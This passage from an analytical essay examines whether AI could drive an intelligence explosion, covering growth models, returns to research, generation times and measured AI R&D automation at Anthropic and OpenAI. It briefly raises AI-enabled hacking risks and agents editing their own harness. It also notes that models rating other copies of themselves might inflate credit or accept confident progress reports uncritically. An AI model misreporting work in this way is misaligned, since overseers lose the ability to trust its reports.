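Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time, with a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, the growth rate reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. So in this model, weak links delay an explosion until automation has removed the last of them.

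Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this one assumption. Another critic, Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), mainly because automation might come earlier than Jones considers. Neither side can settle this with past data, because no earlier technology could do most cognitive work.

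The model is also a poor fit for AI research, because Jones and Tonetti assume that producing ideas takes the same mix of tasks as producing everything else, so one process of automation covers both. In their model, a shortage of people to wire buildings or teach in kindergartens therefore also holds back research. An AI laboratory needs electricians but not kindergarten teachers, and AI might take over most of its work long before it takes over most of the economy. AI could then progress very quickly while GDP grows slowly. The laboratory would be limited by its own weak links, such as the supply of chips and the time that experiments take.

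### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more radical objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind can't become arbitrarily intelligent on its own, because intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems to solve. For example, children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. People with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, so Chollet saw no reason to expect an exceptionally intelligent machine to do so.

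Chollet argued that human civilisation designs AI, with its books, computers and millions of researchers, and that no single brain could do it. He inferred that no single AI could design a better one either. He added that although civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving, progress has been roughly linear. Physics, for example, arguably advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

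Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He agreed that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings but saw no proof that it needs a lot. He suggested that an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days, since DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had just taken three days to surpass everything people had learned about Go, without studying any human games. He also thought that the narrow range of human ability was a poor guide to how capable a mind could be, since nobody could have inferred from the smartest chimpanzee that humans would walk on the Moon. Against Chollet's claim that progress is linear, he pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. He broadly accepted Chollet's description of recent science but blamed bureaucracy for the lack of faster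 progress.

Later results have undermined part of Chollet's case. In 2017, he described AI systems as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", which was true then but is not true of today's general models. He later created ARC, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar problems. The Decoder reports that he regards 2024 as a turning point, because models began to adapt while working on a task, and a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 matched human performance on ARC. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Chollet as calling the first version of the test the "most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". Passing it is therefore a modest achievement by his standards, but fixed, narrow skills couldn't explain it.

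His point about culture has held up better, though it may not slow AI down much. General models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, which is the kind of dependence he had in mind, but a model can absorb that text within months of training. Knowledge that nobody has written down yet is harder to acquire. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because the rules of Go are simple and exact. There are no such rules for how a new drug behaves in the body, so someone has to test the drug and wait for the results.

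Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated this kind of waiting with artificial agents that chose which hypotheses to test. More intelligent agents chose better, but each test took the same time whichever agent ran it. An agent that deliberately picked the best hypothesis 90% of the time finished up to 8.9 times as fast as one that did so 10% of the time. Yet when each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a physical laboratory, even an agent that always chose best needed about 900 units of time, compared with about 9 when tests were quick. An agent can therefore be much faster than other researchers and still make slow progress. The simulation assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test or replace it with a calculation, and Luuk says the limit is weaker in purely digital fields. Much of AI research is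 digital, so this bottleneck probably affects it less than medicine or engineering, but a long training run is also an experiment that takes time.

### How far a slowdown would go

The best reply to the evidence on research productivity is that AI labour could grow much faster than human research staff did. The chip industry took over forty years to increase its research effort 18-fold. *From AGI to ASI* reports trends in hardware spending and computing costs that, if both continued, could increase the number of AI workers at a given level of skill about tenfold a year (2.5 × 4). At that rate, an 18-fold increase would take about fifteen months. The gain in research would be smaller, because many of the workers would duplicate each other's efforts, and they would compete with their own experiments for chips. Still, the chip industry's research effort doubled only about once a decade, so its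 record is a poor guide to what a workforce growing tenfold a year could achieve.

Bottlenecks may also limit progress only after large gains. In the ten-stage example, the project ends up ten times faster, and a field that kept up that pace would make a decade of progress in one year. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers to experiment on. He guesses, without giving a calculation, that progress might be 50 times faster, which would fit ten years of research into about ten weeks. He also expects intelligent agents to look for ways around bottlenecks, as people have done throughout economic history. The sceptic can answer that some delays, such as building a power station, have no quick substitute, but would have to show that these delays limit progress before large gains occur.

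Even a finite speed-up could be dangerous. Yudkowsky rejects the inference "bounded, therefore harmless", pointing out that a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite. Charles Jones, who worked on both the study of research productivity and the weak-links model, warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks (quoted in Kling, *AI links, 8/21/2026*, 2026). To make an economy much richer, AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain, but an attacker needs to break only one. Someone with an AI that was superhuman at software engineering and ordinary at everything else might hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

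Thorstad would reply that such disasters fall well short of human extinction. He thinks that people who fear extinction without an explosion have to explain how systems that are much less powerful could cause it, and he notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not be enough. Slower growth would give everyone else more time to respond, but how much more depends on when the slowdown begins. If AI had already become far better than people at AI research by then, most of that time might be gone.

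## When feedback makes progress accelerate

Research gets harder as it advances, but AI could do more and more of it, because a more efficient model does more work on the same chips. Economists have a standard equation for weighing these two effects, and several researchers applied it to AI in 2026.

### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a model of technology in general. In Ord's notation, it is:

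dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means efficiency, or how much useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power.
- dA/dt is the rate at which *A* rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is at most 1 and describes how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
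- β is greater than 0 and describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant. Once *A* has quadrupled, its yearly percentage growth is half what it was at the start.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If *C* is the computing power they run on, then *L* = *CA*, because a laboratory can run twice as many copies of a system that is twice as efficient. Replacing *L* with *CA* gives:

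dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the laboratory gets no more chips, *C* is constant and we can combine it with δ into a single constant, *k*:

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

A higher *A* now has two opposite effects on research. It supplies more researchers, which λ describes, and it leaves harder problems, which β describes. If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and growth accelerates. If β is larger, *r* is below 1 and the percentage growth rate falls.

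Tom Davidson, who has co-written several papers on the subject, uses *r* for the ratio λ/β instead. Both versions of *r* pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, Ord's *r* is 1.2 and Davidson's is 1.4. Here, *r* always has Ord's meaning, and the "return to research" is λ/β.

To see what *r* does, let *A* start at 1 and let *k* be 1 per year. For any *r* other than 1, the solution is:

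A(t) = [1 − (r − 1)t]^(−1/(r − 1))

With *r* at 1.2, the first doubling takes about 0.65 years and each later one is about 13% shorter than the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into five years, so *A* reaches infinity. With *r* at 0.8, the first doubling takes about 0.74 years and each later one is about 15% longer than the one before. *A* still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

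| Growth in *A* | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling | 0.74 years | 0.69 years | 0.65 years |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 15 years | 6.9 years | 3.75 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 75 years | 13.9 years | 4.7 years |

When *r* is 0.8 rather than 1.2, the first doubling takes only five weeks longer, but the millionfold increase takes sixteen times as long. Early progress is therefore weak evidence of which case applies, especially when the measurements are rough.

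Speed is also distinct from acceleration. If *k* were 10 instead of 1, the laboratory with *r* at 0.8 would complete its ten doublings in 1.5 years, well before the accelerating laboratory in the table. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) draws the same distinction. More money or staff can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and self-amplifying progress can look ordinary at first.

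### Each turn of the loop takes time

The equation treats progress as continuous, but Ord points out that feedback in AI research comes in separate turns. A person or system has to design an improvement, build it into a new model and put that model to work before the improvement can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of one turn the generation time.

If every turn takes at least a month, there can be at most 120 turns in ten years. Each turn adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* is still finite after ten years, however large the improvements are. Growth can be much faster than exponential, but *A* can't become infinite in a finite time, even if the same equation would diverge when time is continuous.

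Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many turns.
2. The gains from all the turns add up to infinity.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* years. The turns get shorter, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no finite total, so *A* doesn't diverge in finite time, even if every turn multiplies it by an astronomical number. If the *n*th turn takes 1/*n*^1.01 years instead, the total is finite, and *A* diverges even if the *n*th turn adds only 1/*n* to it. Whether *A* diverges in finite time therefore depends mostly on how quickly the turns get shorter, and very little on the size of each gain.

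Yudkowsky's speed explosion, in which AI researchers speed up the computers they run on, meets both conditions. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the same process in 1985, with doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on. Ord's objection doesn't rule this process out, because each generation takes half as long as the last. However, chip factories can't retool in ever shorter times.

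Real generation times are far from zero. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a leading new model takes about three months, though refining an existing model takes much less. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. AI might shorten all these delays, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that they could approach zero.

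Some feedback loops are already very short. An agent can redesign its own harness in seconds. This is the closest existing thing to the classic self-modifying program. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same, because the harness is only a small part of what determines how well the agent does research.

Progress can still be extremely fast when generations have a minimum length. Suppose each turn multiplies *A* by 1.5, the first turn takes a year, and each later turn is 10% shorter. Without a minimum, *A* would diverge after ten years. If no turn can take less than a month, the process reaches that limit after about nine years and *A* stays finite. But from then on, *A* grows 1.5-fold every month, or about 130-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold in the first year.

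Ord considers a sequence like this plausible and divides it into phases. Progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine timescales and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, *A* levels off as it approaches some ceiling. The limits of intelligence itself might set that ceiling, but the hardware, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data could stop the process much earlier.

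The result makes it less likely that the rate of progress would literally become infinite, but it doesn't imply that AI research would be slow. That limit would hardly matter to the people who have to respond to the progress.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Burtsev expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease or the *k* of Fermi's nuclear pile. It is the number of further improvements that one improvement leads to after a full cycle of development:

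R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, improvements multiply from cycle to cycle. Even then, an improvement can multiply by at most *R* per cycle, however much research a laboratory does, so the length of a cycle limits the speed of progress.

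*R* can also rise above 1 and then fall again. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it starts at 0.75 because half of the potential benefit is lost on the way to the next model. It rises slightly above 1 as less is lost, then drops as the remaining improvements get harder. Feedback still cuts the time to reach the scenario's threshold for human-level AI from 24 years to about 13. The scenario shows that temporary acceleration can have lasting effects, but its timings are not forecasts because Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration.

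In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to use data to estimate how strong the feedback is. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

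Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, so an elasticity of 2 means that a 1% increase in the input raises the output by 2%. To find the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. For AI research, progress accelerates if:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

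They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the return to research at 1, because both the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and scores, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The middle term then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

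So the feedback sustains itself if each additional point of capability makes research at least 15% more productive. In that case, a one-point gain leads to about 15% more research effort, which makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. That efficiency adds about one more point, matching the original gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so under this model, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

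Nobody has measured this effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers, a fourfold gain by the end. That works out to about 9% per point, well below 15%, so they conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

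Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this conclusion:

| Change in assumptions | Threshold per point | Estimated gain per point | Would progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | No |
| Engineers became only twice as productive | 15% | 4% | No |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points | 15% | 19% | Yes |
| Algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, not 3 | 7% | 9% | Yes |

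The alternative figures are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues also expect later points to have contributed more than earlier ones, which would put the current gain above the average. Their review of the evidence includes an estimate of tenfold annual progress in algorithms.

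The calculation has other weaknesses that are harder to quantify. The fourfold figure is about engineers' work, but research effort also includes experiments, which AI assistance may not speed up as much. The survey comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference comes from a different model. The calculation is more useful for identifying what laboratories should measure than for deciding whether acceleration has begun.

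Feedback that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of its own development until another part limits overall progress. For example, if low-level code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. A laboratory's progress might accelerate for a few months while AI made such improvements, then slow down when they ran out.

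### How large the returns to research are

The longest-running attempt to settle the question uses past progress in software to measure the return to research, λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If a field's efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. A return above 1 means that each doubling of efficiency supplies enough AI labour to make the next doubling come sooner.

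*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Efficiency growth compared with input growth in several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
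| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. This evidence makes accelerating software progress a serious possibility, but not a confident prediction. Research productivity has fallen steeply in other industries, but software can still meet the threshold if efficiency grows faster than research input, which can happen even as ideas get much harder to find.

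Tadepalli's estimate of the return is close to the threshold between the two outcomes. He estimates that AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while leading laboratories' staff grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. If computing power for experiments also counts as a research input, the input grew at about 1.15 and the return falls to 0.8, which is below the threshold.

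Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration, assuming that regulation or conflict doesn't get in the way. They raise this to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, because chip technology has historically doubled about five times for each doubling of its research inputs. They raise it to about 90% if robots also build the chip factories, since a workforce that can build copies of itself can double repeatedly. These figures are judgements based on the evidence rather than calculations. The feedback loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, since building factories takes longer than training models.

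Several weak loops can also combine to produce acceleration. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek developed a general method for combining loops in a 2026 working paper, and Cunningham and colleagues apply the method to AI. Suppose better algorithms feed back into research with a strength of 0.6, and the income from better AI pays for more chips and data with a strength of 0.5. Neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 could. An estimate that covers only software may therefore miss some of the feedback, though buying chips adds a delay that writing better code doesn't.

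### When experiments need chips

AI researchers need computing power both to run and to test their ideas, but the standard model includes only the first use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of released models. A shortage of chips could therefore hold back even a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers.

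How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is 0 if research needs them in fixed proportions and above 1 if one can readily replace the other. They got opposite answers from two specifications:

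- When they counted all research computing as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This makes labour and computing power good substitutes.
- When they counted the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of the leading models, it was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is indistinguishable from 0, which means that labour can't replace experiments at all.

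Suppose AI multiplies a laboratory's research labour by ten while its chips stay the same. In the specification where the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0, research output doesn't increase if experiments were already the limit. In the one where it is 2.58, output rises about 4.6-fold if the two inputs were equally important to begin with.

Which specification is better depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If ideas that work in a small model usually work in a large one, researchers can test many of them with little computing power, and the first specification is more accurate. If they have to try each idea at full scale, the second is more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive and suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and computing power to see what difference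 it makes. This would be expensive but would address the question much more directly than price data.

A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues adds to the doubts about progress on fixed hardware. They retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the models' scale, and the rest came from changes whose benefit depended on it. If such changes help only when models keep getting larger, AI could achieve less without more chips than past progress in algorithms suggests.

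However, researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to train larger models. An AI restricted to a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for different improvements. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid progress might still be possible on fixed hardware if research changes direction. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, so it's unclear how many such improvements exist.

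### Whether cheap labour amounts to greater intelligence

In the standard model, AI labour becomes more abundant, but no AI system becomes more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as a kind of lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on increasing their intelligence and would presumably do so if that helped more.

This lower bound holds only if the AI can already do the whole job. Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats enough mediocre researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. It implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

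He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. When AI takes over some tasks, human researchers move to the ones that remain.

Efficiency alone eventually stops helping because the human tasks become weak links. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by at most:

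(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he sets at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research becomes at most about 6 times as productive, however cheap AI labour gets. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit rises to about 370 times.

Capability alone isn't enough for acceleration either. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to another 100. Even if the AI can do every research task, the laboratory can't do more work than 200 researchers. If the AI learns new tasks without getting more efficient, the laboratory only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Acceleration therefore requires a return above 1 on both kinds of progress.

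Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, the return on efficiency is above 1 in 56% of cases, the return on capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The return on efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of cases, which makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck.

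The high figure for capability depends on a long chain of assumptions. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task would take a skilled person if an AI can complete it half the time. He then estimates how research work is divided between short and long tasks, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. But his estimate for long tasks is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If he includes all tasks of more than an hour, each doubling automates only about 30%.

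Time horizons are also a poor measure of intelligence beyond the kinds of tasks METR tests. Ord points out that an AI's horizon could become infinite if it stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Such an AI might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, which would leave it less capable than people in important ways.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost of their improvements with that of human labour. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for longer. This suggests that running an agent for longer doesn't necessarily give it the ideas a better researcher would have, though the result comes from one optimisation problem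 and a single run.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the economy as a whole. AI might keep getting better at problems with answers that are easy to check, including much of coding and mathematics, while improving slowly at work that requires judgement. AI research would then accelerate without a comparable increase in general intelligence. But an AI that was good only at improving algorithms might also discover one that learns from far fewer examples, and use it to gain broader abilities.

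Tadepalli's model leaves out another route to greater intelligence. If an AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as an efficiency gain on that task, equivalent to cheaper labour. Yet a few excellent choices might be worth more than any number of ordinary ones. Models based on labour could therefore overestimate progress because they leave out tasks that AI can't do, or underestimate it because they leave out ideas that no number of weaker researchers would have had.

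### Whose progress the equations describe

Like Bostrom's rate equation, dA/dt = kA^r has the same form whether *A* belongs to one program that rewrites its own code or to a whole industry. The generation time could likewise be the time an agent takes to modify itself or the time a laboratory takes to train a successor. An *r* above 1 would mean that progress accelerates, but we couldn't infer from it what kind of system was making the progress.

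An industry can pass the threshold even if none of its members would alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other. Progress at either laboratory alone would die down, since 0.7 is less than 1. But with both laboratories, each improvement leads to 1.2 more in total, so their progress accelerates. Burtsev proves a general version of this result for any number of organisations that learn from each other.

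The choice also affects the estimates. Tadepalli's efficiency figures come from models that many organisations built, but he divides them by the growth in staff at leading laboratories. He notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise the return on efficiency from 1.07 to more than 4. That would put the industry far above the threshold, even if none of its systems had ever improved itself.

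## Where AI improvement now takes place

In 2019, Drexler predicted that AI would improve through a development process rather than inside a single agent that changes itself, and that specialised services would do most of the work in that process. The first prediction could be right and the second wrong, for example if a laboratory handed all its research to one general agent that trained a successor every few months and never altered itself. The evidence published up to November 2026 supports the first prediction fairly well, but laboratories have built the development process mainly from general models.

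### One turn of the cycle

Anthropic has described how it uses its model Claude to develop the next Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

In one turn of the cycle, a researcher might notice that the current model loses track of its goal during long tasks and decide that the next one should do better. She tells Claude what to investigate and how to measure success. Claude writes the code for several experiments, runs them on small models and reports which changes helped. A separate copy of Claude checks the code for bugs and security flaws before it is merged into the company's codebase, and an engineer may review it too. Researchers decide which results to trust and which changes to include in the next large training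 run. That run produces a new set of weights. The company tests the new model and decides whether to release it. Staff use the new model in their own research, so the next turn starts with a better assistant.

| Step | Who mostly does it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | Nothing yet |
| Proposing experiments | People, increasingly with Claude | Nothing yet |
| Writing code | Claude | The company's codebase |
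| Reviewing code | Claude and people | The company's codebase |
| Running experiments with a set goal | Claude | Small test models |
| Planning the large training run | People, with Claude's help | The design of the successor |
| Training the successor | Training software, which people oversee | A new set of weights |
| Approving release | People | The model that customers use |

Claude doesn't change its own weights in this cycle, and the improvement appears in its successor. Claude comes closest to modifying itself when it writes code, since some of that code may be part of the harness it runs in. Even then, people set the goal and can reject the edit.

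### Which steps AI does well

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Other companies report a similar trend. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites 50% of new code at Google. The typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

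Claude is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't imply that AI could speed up the training of a leading model 52-fold.

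In a more open-ended project, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

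Claude does less well at judging what is worth trying. Anthropic found 129 moments in records of real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose well four times out of five, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion only about 29% of the time overall (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). Claude could still help a stuck researcher, but it would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

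*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), an independent study, supports this division between carrying out research and judging it. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases can't establish how often AI agents fail at open-ended research, but they contrast with Anthropic's project, where the agents could use a score to check whether they were making progress.

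Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than people think, because ideas that transform the field arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making systems larger and fixing what breaks. It also argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because each researcher could direct far more work. This is plausible, but human attention would then be the scarce resource. The company says that code review is already a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

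### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

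More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and in roughly two thirds of it, Claude collaborated under close direction. None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, develop a solution, test it and put it into use by itself. Claude can "lead" a task even when a person chose it and will check the work.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the work. A model might give too much credit to other copies of itself, or accept a confident progress report without question. The increase since February is harder to dismiss than the level, because a constant bias would have affected both the February figure and the later one. However, a newer model might rate work differently from an older one.

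The share of tasks that AI leads can also rise without AI replacing anyone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so probably nobody would have done it. If a team does 100 tasks a month and Claude leads 35 extra tasks that the team would otherwise have skipped, Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but people still do all the work they did before. If the extra tasks are minor, research may hardly speed up.

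OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A success rate that includes such tasks is weak evidence of how well the agents would do alone. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

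### How much faster research has become

Automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research. METR tried to measure the pace directly by studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to staff interviews, data about training and computing power, and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that in October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

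The more precise figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate. If 80% of the additional speed came from AI, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

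In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and even if the figure were accurate, the company wouldn't necessarily be progressing 12 times as fast. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of a project and didn't affect the other half, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The large gains that individuals reported are therefore compatible with the much smaller gain that METR found.

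Anthropic's estimates had been lower. In September, it had found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in that month's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the later documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make a single jump less plausible, though they cover only a few months.

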